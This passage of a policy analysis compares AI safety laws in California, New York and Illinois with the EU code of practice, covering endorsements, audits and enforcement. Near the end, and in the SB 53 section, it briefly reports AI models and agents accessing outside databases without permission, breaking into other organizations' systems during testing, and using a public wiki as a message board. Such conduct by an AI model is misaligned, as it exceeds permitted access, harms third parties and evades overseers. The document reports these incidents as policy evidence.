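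The state has not yet published the figures that would help most in judging whether SB 53 changes companies' conduct. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must report each year on the incidents and whistleblower complaints they have reviewed, but their first reports are not due until January 2027. Anthropic gave the clearest early response to the law by publishing its compliance plan before SB 53 took effect. But Anthropic said it already met most of the requirements, so its response is weak evidence of whether the law changes conduct.

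California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, the most prominent enforcement case of 2026, didn't rely on SB 53. The September amendments may help explain why SB 53 is less useful in such cases. The July text would have required a developer to report any loss of control over a model that damaged property. The final law requires a report only if the loss of control causes death or bodily injury, or if the incident falls into another category, such as a catastrophe or dangerous deception by the model.

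*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report by Ziosi and colleagues on how to implement SB 53, said that risks that were hypothetical when the law passed had since been documented. It reported that models had exploited unknown software flaws and accessed outside databases without permission. The report treats SB 53 as a first step that should produce evidence for later rules, and calls on California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Newsom's recommendations that month went further, calling for mandatory independent oversight, a stronger form of the checking that the legislature had removed from SB 53 a year earlier.

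On the evidence so far, SB 53 mostly turned voluntary practices into legal duties and gave the state new ways to get information. It may have changed more at developers that had disclosed little before, but the EU code began to call for safety frameworks from most of the same companies at about the same time. Unlike the code, SB 53 requires companies to publish their frameworks in full except for limited redactions, so the best sign that it changed a company's conduct would be a detailed framework that the company had kept private until the law took effect.

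## New York and Illinois: endorsement after and before passage

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025, almost three months before Anthropic endorsed SB 53. The public record contains no endorsement of the New York bill by a frontier developer before that vote. OpenAI and Anthropic voiced support only in December, when Governor Hochul signed the bill on the condition that the legislature would weaken it. In Illinois, both companies supported SB 315 before it passed, and the law includes an audit requirement that New York legislators had dropped. Comparing the two states is therefore a useful test of what an endorsement can add, although much else changed in the year between the votes.

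### A strict bill passes in New York

When Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, his memo listed four requirements for developers: have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) traces each requirement through the bill's later versions. The early text also required yearly independent audits and allowed penalties of up to 15 percent of a developer's computing costs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was introduced* (2025).

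By June, legislators had removed both the audits and the whistleblower protections. Neither appears in the text they passed, which AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces. Bores said that state labor law already covered most of the conduct in the whistleblower section, but he gave no such public reason for dropping the audits. The passed text shows that the audits were gone before the bill reached Hochul, which contradicts the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' later claim that New York passed an audit requirement and then lost it in months of negotiations under heavy industry influence. The legislators may have been responding to companies, or trying to limit opposition before it formed.

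The bill was still much stricter than SB 53. Like SB 1047, it banned developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries from a biological weapon. It gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Its main duties applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, whatever their revenue. It also covered some smaller models trained on a frontier model's output (distillation).

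Two days before the vote, the AI Alliance (2025), writing on behalf of open-source developers, academics and nonprofits, told legislative leaders that the bill would undermine New York's role as a hub for AI innovation. Around this time, Anthropic's Jack Clark wrote publicly that the company had given feedback on the bill and still had concerns. He thought that the definition of a safety incident was too broad, that 72 hours was too short to report one, and that the state could impose fines of millions of dollars for minor technical violations. Bores replied that the bill applied only to a few very well-funded companies, and that financial firms already had 72 hours to report cyberattacks.

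New York is therefore a second case, after SB 1047, of a legislature passing a strict bill without a developer's endorsement. But the vote is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because New York legislators know the governor may rewrite what they pass. According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, Hochul had negotiated changes to about one in seven of the bills sent to her, more than any of her predecessors. A legislator with doubts about the bill could have voted for it expecting her to soften it.

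### Hochul's counteroffer

New York legislators traditionally don't send a bill to the governor until she asks for it, and Hochul didn't ask for the RAISE Act until December. She then returned it with the text crossed out and replaced almost word for word with that of SB 53, according to people who had reviewed the document, cited in Axios's *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*.

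AI companies and start-ups had asked for major changes and suggested that the bill follow SB 53 more closely. This sequence is strong evidence that companies influenced the content, but it isn't conclusive, because Hochul had her own reasons to copy California. In her signing statement, she praised the "unified benchmark" that the two states had created (Andrews, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*).

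Negotiations soon stalled. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), Hochul treated her proposal as a best offer, and the legislators could not accept such a weak bill. She reportedly threatened a veto if they refused. She could also have let the bill die by not acting before the end of the year, so the sponsors had to compare her offer with having no law. But Hochul needed the sponsors too, since only the legislature could enact her changes.

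They reached a deal, and she signed the bill on December 19. The New York State Assembly version of the chapter amendment repeals and replaces the RAISE Act's original text. The new text even repeats California's finding that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice. The table compares the result with the two texts the negotiators started from.

| Subject | Passed by the legislature in June | SB 53, the basis of Hochul's offer | Final New York law |
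|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as SB 53 |
| Unreasonably dangerous models | Developer may not deploy them | No ban | No ban |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Safety plan | Describes testing "in detail" | Describes how the developer "approaches" each subject | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject |
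| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who receives incident reports | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

The legislators did best on reporting and supervision. Large developers will pay for the new office through fees. The department can write rules, possibly including further reporting requirements, so it may be able to strengthen the law without another legislative vote. The law also starts the 72-hour reporting period as soon as a developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred.

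They lost the ban on dangerous models and the coverage of distilled models, and the maximum penalties fell by 90%. City & State points out that the original spending threshold would also have covered Chinese developers with lower revenues and companies that raise billions from investors but earn little.

The outcome on Anthropic's complaints was mixed. The maximum fines fell sharply, and the definition of an incident became much narrower. The June text had included any case in which a model acted without a user's request, if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. The final text counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury or fits another category, such as dangerous deception by the model. But legislators won back the 72-hour deadline by bargaining with the governor, although Clark had specifically objected to it and no developer had endorsed the bill.

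SB 53 gave Hochul a milder text to offer in place of the RAISE Act that the legislature had passed, so a win for advocates in California helped to weaken their bill in New York. But SB 53 may also have saved the RAISE Act from a veto like SB 1047's, by giving a hesitant governor something she was willing to sign. Bores said the deal had proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

### Whether the companies' support was an endorsement

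OpenAI and Anthropic told The New York Times at the signing that they supported the RAISE Act. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said the company still preferred a federal standard but called the combination of the New York and California laws "a big step in the right direction". He was praising the similarity of the two laws more than anything particular to New York's.

Hochul and the legislators had already agreed on the text by then, so the companies were accepting a law whose passage was no longer in doubt. No evidence has emerged that they had privately promised Hochul their support earlier. They were not necessarily reluctant, since the law was much closer to the one the industry had asked for.

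Both sides later described these events in ways that suited them. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that in April 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson cited the company's collaboration with lawmakers in California and New York to pass safety frameworks and penalties, although OpenAI had taken no public position on California's SB 53 before Newsom signed it. The New York bill's sponsors said in a press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), that technology lobbyists and venture capitalists spent millions trying to kill the bill or water it down. Neither account explains why Hochul signed it, but the known facts suggest that she did so because the legislators accepted most of her text.

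### The Illinois bill that OpenAI backed first

In Illinois, OpenAI initially supported SB 3444, a bill to protect frontier developers from lawsuits. A developer would not have been liable if its model caused at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The protection extended to cases where a model helped someone make a biological or nuclear weapon. A developer would have qualified only if it had published a safety plan and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's global affairs team testified for the bill, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*.

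Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez, the company's head of state and local government relations, told Munis that a good transparency law should not provide a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic supported another bill, SB 3261, which would have required public plans for safety and child protection, set up incident reporting, and made developers liable if their models seriously harmed children.

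Legal experts told Munis in April that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. Anat Lior of Drexel University said companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are usually liable for the harm they cause, whatever their state of mind. The bill would have made victims prove intent or recklessness, which she thought would be very hard in a case involving AI. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on stricter liability bills, called the approach "pretty indefensible".

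SB 3444 seems to have stalled. When two OpenAI executives wrote about Illinois's progress on AI safety in July, both praised SB 315 and neither mentioned SB 3444, the liability bill. By then, SB 3444's sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, had joined SB 315 as a co-sponsor. This evidence is indirect, and legislators could still revive SB 3444, as they did SB 315 after it had been idle for more than a year.

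If SB 3444 did fail, OpenAI's endorsement was not enough to pass it, which counts against the idea that a leading developer can get whatever it wants from a state legislature. But this evidence is limited, because another leading developer opposed the bill and legislators had obvious reasons to dislike it. An endorsement could still help a bill that legislators already find attractive.

### SB 315 passes in little more than two weeks

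SB 315 moved very quickly. Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed her first amendment to the dormant bill on May 11, 2026, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records the following votes:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| May 13 | Senate Executive Committee approves the first amendment | 13–0 |
| May 20 | The same committee approves the second amendment | 13–0 |
| May 21 | Senate adopts four amendments and passes the bill | 52–5 |
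| May 26 | House Executive Committee approves it | 12–0 |
| May 27 | House passes it | 110–0 |
| July 6 | Governor Pritzker signs it | – |

OpenAI and Anthropic testified in support of the Illinois bill while it was before the legislature, according to *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026). Their support was a true endorsement because the bill could still have failed. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) also reports that both companies endorsed the bill before it passed in May.

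The trade associations fought the audit requirement. NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress called it premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. TechNet made a similar complaint in committee. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, said audits would be too expensive for firms with few or no lawyers. The bill's main duties applied only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but Kudon called this "actually not that much money" in a fast-growing industry.

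During these two weeks, the sponsors amended the bill to specify who could perform an audit and what it should cover, and to add protections for proprietary information. They also moved a 2027 deadline to 2028, when the audits begin, and expanded what a safety framework must contain. As in New York, large developers would have to file disclosure statements and pay fees. Another amendment clarified that the act created no new civil liability.

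Schweikert names four sources of requests and recommendations for these changes: the Illinois Emergency Management Agency, Secure AI Project, Anthropic and the Senate Republicans. She doesn't say who asked for what. So an outside advocate and a frontier developer both helped shape the text, but crediting the longer deadline to Anthropic or the stronger framework to Secure AI Project would be a guess. OpenAI also engaged with policymakers "as the bill took shape", according to Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, who wrote the Daily Herald's *Illinois is showing the nation how to govern AI* after the signing.

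The liability clauses show how far OpenAI had moved. SB 3444 would in most cases have prevented victims of a catastrophe from suing. SB 315 created no new right to sue but left any existing rights intact.

The evidence about what the Republicans wanted is better. On May 13, their Senate leader, John Curran, complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbor from becoming an auditor. The amendments then set qualifications for auditors, and two weeks later Curran signed on as a chief co-sponsor. This sequence suggests the amendments helped win him over, although the companies' testimony could also have reassured him.

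The endorsements probably weren't necessary for SB 315 to pass. A bill at that stage needs 30 votes in the Illinois Senate and 60 in the House, so supporters had 22 votes to spare in one chamber and 50 in the other. Governor Pritzker also showed no sign of reluctance, and MultiState described his signature as expected as soon as the legislature had voted. In California, an endorsement could have reassured a governor who had vetoed the previous bill, but Pritzker had no such history.

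SB 315's passage in May didn't depend on OpenAI and Anthropic's endorsement, but it may have depended on their not opposing the bill. The House had extended its deadline for the bill only to May 31, so opponents could have succeeded by delaying it for a few days, without persuading a majority to vote no. A determined campaign by the two companies might have caused that delay.

### Why the audit survived in Illinois

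Illinois's law is the first in the United States to require third-party audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The table compares the circumstances in which legislators in the three states decided whether to require audits.

| | New York | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision on audits | Dropped before the June 2025 vote | Dropped on September 2, 2025 | Enacted, starting in 2028 |
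| Frontier developers publicly endorsing the bill at that point | None | None | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| American frontier AI law already in force | None | None | SB 53 |

The audit may have survived because of developers' endorsements or because SB 53 had made it easier to pass. The pattern fits both explanations equally well, since both conditions were missing in New York and California and present in Illinois. We can't tell from three cases which explanation is right, so the details of the Illinois case matter more.

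The endorsements could have helped by countering the associations' argument that companies could not reasonably submit to audits without established standards, since two of the companies that would be audited were telling the same legislators to pass the bill. The audit requirement was already in the text when Curran questioned it on May 13, so legislators didn't add it in response to the companies' testimony. The endorsements are more likely to have kept the requirement in the bill than to have put it there. Even this is uncertain, because nobody has published evidence that legislators would otherwise have removed it. MultiState's comment that "a sudden change of heart" by a key voice in the debate "didn't hurt" is suitably modest. The key voice is probably OpenAI, which had been promoting SB 3444 only weeks earlier.

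California's SB 53 made the Illinois audit easier to accept, with or without endorsements. The largest developers had been subject to SB 53 since January, so they already had to publish safety frameworks and follow them. The Illinois audit checks only whether they do, not whether a framework is good enough or a model is dangerous. New York dropped its audits before any American state required the frameworks that auditors would have checked.

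The audit's narrow scope may also explain why two developers supported it. NYU Stern points out that several companies' frameworks contain commitments too vague to audit, such as a statement that a company "may" seek outside advice. A developer can make its audit easier to pass by promising less. The law does require auditors to have technical expertise and no financial conflict of interest, and their pay can't depend on the result. State officials will receive their findings, and the public will see a summary.

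Concern about AI had grown as well. Scott Wisor, Secure AI Project's policy director, told legislators that three leading developers had reported in their own safety evaluations that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic had said that its Mythos model was too powerful to release to the public. Secure AI Project could make this case without building a model because the companies had supplied the evidence. Wisor also said that models' capabilities were doubling every four months, which would have given Illinois legislators more reason for concern than New York's had a year earlier.

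Growing concern could have led legislators to demand more and also persuaded OpenAI and Anthropic that opposing an audit would look bad. The endorsements and the audit would then have a common cause, and simply comparing the three states would overstate the endorsements' effect. But concern alone doesn't explain why legislators chose an audit over larger fines or a ban on dangerous models. They chose a measure that advocates had already drafted in two states and that two major developers could accept.

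A common explanation for the companies' support is that they want uniform rules. OpenAI calls its strategy "reverse federalism". In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Lehane describes this as states passing matching laws until they amount to a national standard, which Congress can then adopt. He warns against "policy creep", meaning states adding their own requirements, and wants to leave national security and highly technical reviews to the federal government.

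This strategy explains why OpenAI would welcome a third law based on SB 53, but not why it would welcome the audit. A company that wanted only uniformity should have asked Illinois to copy California exactly. Kudon argued for uniformity in committee, complaining that the audit violated the principle of "three states all following the same framework". The industry had successfully used the same argument in New York five months earlier.

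OpenAI instead changed its description of the standard. In December 2025 Lehane had praised the combination of two state laws, neither of which required audits. By July 2026 he listed independent audits, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the three core elements on which states should align, although only Illinois required audits. O'Leary praised the audit as a more rigorous form of accountability and described Illinois's expansion of the California and New York laws as "reverse federalism in action". The company may have come to believe that audits were useful. It may also have decided that a modest audit was worth accepting to get a third state law on the same template, particularly if stricter ideas were gaining support. Lehane acknowledges that bills often include extra provisions to win enough votes.

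OpenAI's new position matters for advocates whatever the reason for it. If a leading developer treats audits as part of the national standard, its allies will find it harder to dismiss audits as one state's odd requirement. But Lehane, who includes audits in his list of core elements, also warns against adding to that list, so OpenAI could cite the standard against an advocate who wants a ban on releasing dangerous models. Jonathan Iwry of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab raised this worry about SB 315, calling the bill a positive step but asking whether such laws would lead to stronger rules or fix a modest baseline in place for years.

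OpenAI's and Anthropic's endorsements probably mattered more to the audit than to the bill's passage. The audit was the provision that other technology groups attacked and that legislators elsewhere had given up when no developer supported their bill. But SB 53 and growing public concern had already made the audit easier to win, and the associations had failed to turn even one House member against the bill.

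New York may provide a better test. On May 15, 2026, two days after the Illinois audit had its first hearing, Gounardes introduced a bill to add yearly third-party checks to the RAISE Act. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) would go further than Illinois in one respect, since developers could use only state-accredited verifiers from 2029. The verifiers would also have to identify where a framework was too vague to check properly. A matching bill, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), followed on July 29, three weeks after Pritzker signed SB 315. If New York adopts the requirement without developers' support, the template and public concern will seem to explain the Illinois audit better than developers' endorsement does.

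## What developers' signatures added to the EU code

The EU's AI Act had been law for almost a year when the EU published its code of practice in July 2025, whereas American bills had not yet become law when developers endorsed them. A developer that refused to sign the code still had to obey the Act. The signatures could therefore affect only how companies complied and how easily regulators could check, not whether Europe would regulate frontier models.

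### Binding duties and a voluntary code

Article 53 of the Act applies to every company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, each company must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to the companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose systemic risk.

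Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the European market and can spread at scale. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. The European Commission can also designate other models, for instance because they have many users, according to its answers to common questions. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

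The Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough or how long a delay is undue, and Article 56 leaves such details to codes of practice. Under the code, a signatory promises to send a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach, and within 15 days if a model has seriously harmed someone's health. Each signatory must also decide who in the company oversees, owns and monitors risk, and who independently checks the result. That commitment still leaves room for argument. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of that commitment alone, offers a detailed checklist because companies need more clarity about what it means.

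Companies could not count on avoiding detailed rules by blocking the code. Under Article 56 of the AI Act, the Commission could impose common rules itself if no adequate code existed by August 2, 2025 (ai-act-law.eu). It can also approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU (Future of Life Institute's copy of Article 56). Neither step is automatic, and the code has remained voluntary.

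### What signing changes for a company

A company signs by sending a form to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission says signatories that follow the code will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that show compliance in other ways. Signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the code consistently.

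Signing the code doesn't prove that a company obeys the law. Article 53 grants a presumption of conformity only to companies that follow a harmonized European standard, a more formal kind of technical rule, and only to the extent that the standard covers the relevant duty.

A company that doesn't sign the code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the European Commission then assesses. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its measures with the code's and explain the gaps. It also warns that the company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*.

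| | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duties | Article 53, plus Article 55 for systemic risk | The same |
| Way to show compliance | Follow the code | Show that other measures are adequate |
| Maximum fine | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same |
| Commitments the Commission must consider when setting a fine | Those made in the code, and any made during enforcement | Any made during enforcement |

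The European Commission's *Article 101* limits fines to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €1.5 billion, far above SB 53's cap of $1 million per violation. Before fining a company, the Commission must find that it broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and must hear its defense. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

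The article doesn't specify whether commitments made under the code should raise or lower a fine. A company that kept them could reasonably ask for leniency, but one that broke them may have given the Commission evidence of negligence.

### How the duties became law

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no special rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament added duties for them to its negotiating position in June 2023, seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and proposed mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, two of Europe's leading developers, had lobbied against strict rules. Parliament's negotiators refused to drop the duties, and the December 8 deal set basic duties for all general-purpose models and stricter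 ones for models with systemic risk.

Outside groups had argued for such duties before most politicians took an interest. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, was an early advocate of covering general-purpose models. In April 2023 more than 50 researchers and organizations signed a policy brief, led by people at the AI Now Institute and other research groups, that opposed exempting these models. The signatories argued that developers should not be able to pass responsibility to their customers with a standard legal disclaimer.

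The advocates' influence is hard to separate from ChatGPT's. ChatGPT, used by millions of people, made the gap in the proposal obvious, and Parliament might have filled it anyway. But the advocates had arguments and proposals ready when legislators needed them.

Frontier developers' endorsement can't explain why the binding duties passed. OpenAI lobbied European officials in 2022 against treating general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave Europe if it could not comply, although he withdrew the threat within days. The duties are therefore the clearest case of a frontier AI rule passing without the largest developers' support.

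The three governments still got part of what they wanted. The Act made the duties binding but left their details to codes that companies would help write. Much of the dispute over those details therefore moved from the legislature to the drafting of the code.

### Who shaped the code

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting as chairs and vice-chairs. They included Yoshua Bengio; Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament; and Marta Ziosi, who later led the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* report on SB 53. Nearly 1,000 people and organizations took part. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, then missed the Act's May 2 deadline by ten weeks.

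All participants could comment in writing, but companies had better access to the drafters. After investigating the process, Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that monitors business lobbying, and the German group LobbyControl reported in April 2025 that model providers had been invited to dedicated workshops with the chairs. Civil society groups mostly took part in larger meetings, where they could submit questions online and vote for other people's. The two groups concluded that large technology companies had weakened the code.

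Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate influence, so it had a reason to look for this result. There was also a practical case for separate workshops, since the companies knew which tests they could run and would have to carry out the measures. But the workshops let the companies hear the drafters' doubts and answer them directly, which a written comment doesn't allow.

A notice of the first draft reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2024) lists the chairs' drafting principles: measures should be proportionate to the risks, smaller providers should have simpler options, and requirements should be clear but flexible enough to keep up with the technology. The notice also said the chairs might adjust the measures after receiving feedback. The principles show the drafters' aims, but not whose comments persuaded them.

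Changes between the drafts are better evidence. The first draft contained performance indicators for judging whether a company had carried out a measure. The final code has commitments and measures but no such indicators, which makes it shorter and gives companies more discretion.

The code's treatment of fundamental rights changed more than once. Early drafts included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that companies had to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks that companies could consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that a code could not narrow a law they had passed. The final version requires signatories to consider risks to fundamental rights when they identify systemic risks, but it guarantees full assessment for only four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological,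 radiological and nuclear weapons. So critics partly reversed the third draft's change, and legislators contributed at least as much to this as any company did.

Developers did not win every dispute over the code. In February 2025, Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, called the draft a step in the wrong direction and objected to its provisions on copyright and outside testing. Google signed the final code even though it still asks signatories to have independent evaluators test their most advanced models. Signatories can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for qualified evaluators and can't find any.

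The drafters had a reason to accommodate companies even when the companies' arguments were weak, because a voluntary code that no major developer signed would have embarrassed the Commission and been less useful to it. Meta had warned in February that it would not sign the code as it then stood. This is an example of the anticipated reactions that Hacker and Pierson describe, so the drafts can't show how much the drafters gave up to win signatures.

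### Full signatories, xAI and Meta

The companies announced their decisions in the three weeks after the final code appeared. Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to say they would sign. A week earlier, Mistral's chief executive had signed an open letter asking the EU to pause key parts of the Act for two years. Google agreed to sign but repeated its worry that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe.

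Meta refused to sign. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers catastrophic risks. It called the copyright provisions, which could affect which data it trained on, an overreach.

The list of signatories has changed since then, but it still includes the same frontier developers. The European Commission's page named 28 full signatories in April 2026 and 21 by September. Eight small organizations were no longer listed, and one had joined. Neither list includes any of the leading Chinese developers.

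If signing changed companies' conduct, full signatories should have improved more than Meta. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which grades developers on their safety practices, allows a rough comparison. The Institute published grades in July 2025, before the Commission released its first list of signatories, and again that December.

| Developer | Signed | First published a safety framework | Grade, July 2025 | Grade, December 2025 |
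|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Whole code | 2023 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Whole code | 2023 | C | C+ |
| Google | Whole code | 2024 | C− | C |
| xAI | Safety chapter | February 2025 (draft) | D | D |
| Meta | No | February 2025 | D | D |

The full signatories were already ahead in July, so signing can't have caused most of the difference. More likely, companies with stronger safety practices found the code easier to accept.

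OpenAI's and Google's grades on the index each rose one step after they signed, while the grade of Meta, which did not sign, did not rise. This is what one would expect if signing helped, but the evidence is weak. The index's criteria changed between editions, California enacted SB 53 in the meantime, and five companies are too few to rule out chance. xAI's grade stayed the same even though it signed the chapter closest to what the index measures.

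All five companies had published some kind of safety framework before the final code existed, as they had promised at an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Meta therefore had a framework even though it refused to sign the code, and the other companies' frameworks can't be credited to their signatures.

The companies' safety records don't split cleanly between signatories and non-signatories either. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, refers to high-profile hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which signed the full code, and Meta, which refused. Counting incidents could be unfair to the signatories, since a company that monitors its models closely will find and report more incidents.

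xAI's best-known problem in Europe was largely outside the part of the code that it signed. In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into the social network X after manipulated sexual images made with xAI's Grok appeared there, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It used the Digital Services Act, a separate law for online platforms.

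A better comparison would use the documents that companies give the AI Office. The code requires signatories to send the office their full frameworks and model reports, but to publish only summaries, and only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. Outsiders therefore can't check whether Anthropic's private risk assessments are more thorough than Meta's, or whether either company changed its assessments after July 2025.

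### OpenAI's request to California

In August 2025, a month after announcing that it would sign the EU code, OpenAI tried to use its signature to meet state requirements in California. While the legislature was still considering SB 53, OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote to Governor Newsom. He recommended that California treat developers as compliant if they had signed a parallel framework such as the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

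Lehane argued that overlapping rules would take time without improving safety. The argument had some merit, because developers prepare a safety framework, risk assessments and incident reports under both the code and SB 53, and a company gains nothing by writing the same document again for a second regulator.

But under OpenAI's proposal as worded, a developer could have met California's requirements by signing the code, even if it then didn't follow it. For the first year no regulator could have fined it for breaking that commitment, since the Commission's enforcement powers did not begin until August 2026. California would also have had to rely on a foreign regulator to judge whether a San Francisco company was complying.

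The proposal would have affected the public too. If a signature had replaced SB 53's requirements altogether, Californians might have seen only summaries of developers' frameworks, and employees might have lost the law's whistleblower protections.

The legislature did not adopt the idea for the European code, so OpenAI's letter did not change the law on that point. The letter suggests that OpenAI found the code tolerable, since a company would hardly ask a second government to accept rules it considered unworkable. It also shows how voluntary commitments can weaken binding rules, since a company that has signed a code can cite its signature as a reason not to legislate.

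### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Act's duties for model providers applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine companies for another year (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). During that year the AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it discussed a company's practices and suggested improvements. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission still prefers these talks and reserves its formal powers for cases where they are not enough.

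A package of EU amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Lawfare pointed out in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the delay did not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. However, models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, under a transition period in the original Act.

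The AI Office is small for the work it has to do, so it depends more on companies' cooperation. This makes the code more valuable to it. Before its powers took effect, the office had about 140 staff, only 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. On July 31, the Commission announced a 38-person team for AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). The think tank Pour Demain recommended that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare.

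The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to Borak. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the Commission had left some providers out of the safety requests because it already had a close dialogue with them (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The copyright requests went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions.

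This suggests that cooperating can spare a company some formal scrutiny, at least for a while. Signing the code probably helps, since signatories regularly send information to the AI Office. But the benefit comes from that contact, which a company could presumably have without signing. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in Europe, had seen the office's requests for information from their side. He writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects companies to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way".

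Events in September tested the rule on reporting incidents. OpenAI confirmed on September 5 that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and the Commission said two days later that the company had filed an incident report. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, wouldn't say when it arrived. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers the timing important because OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the episode for weeks. The code's fixed deadlines could make such a delay easier to judge than the Act's ban on "undue delay", if the episode counts as a serious incident they cover.

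On September 11 Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". By then the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Before ordering a recall, its most drastic step, the Commission would normally hold a structured dialogue in which the company could offer commitments, which the Commission could then make binding.

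Full signatories soon became the main targets of enforcement. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the summer's incidents, in which their models broke into other organizations' systems during testing. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Euronews (cited in Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Virkkunen said the requests to advanced developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't escape.

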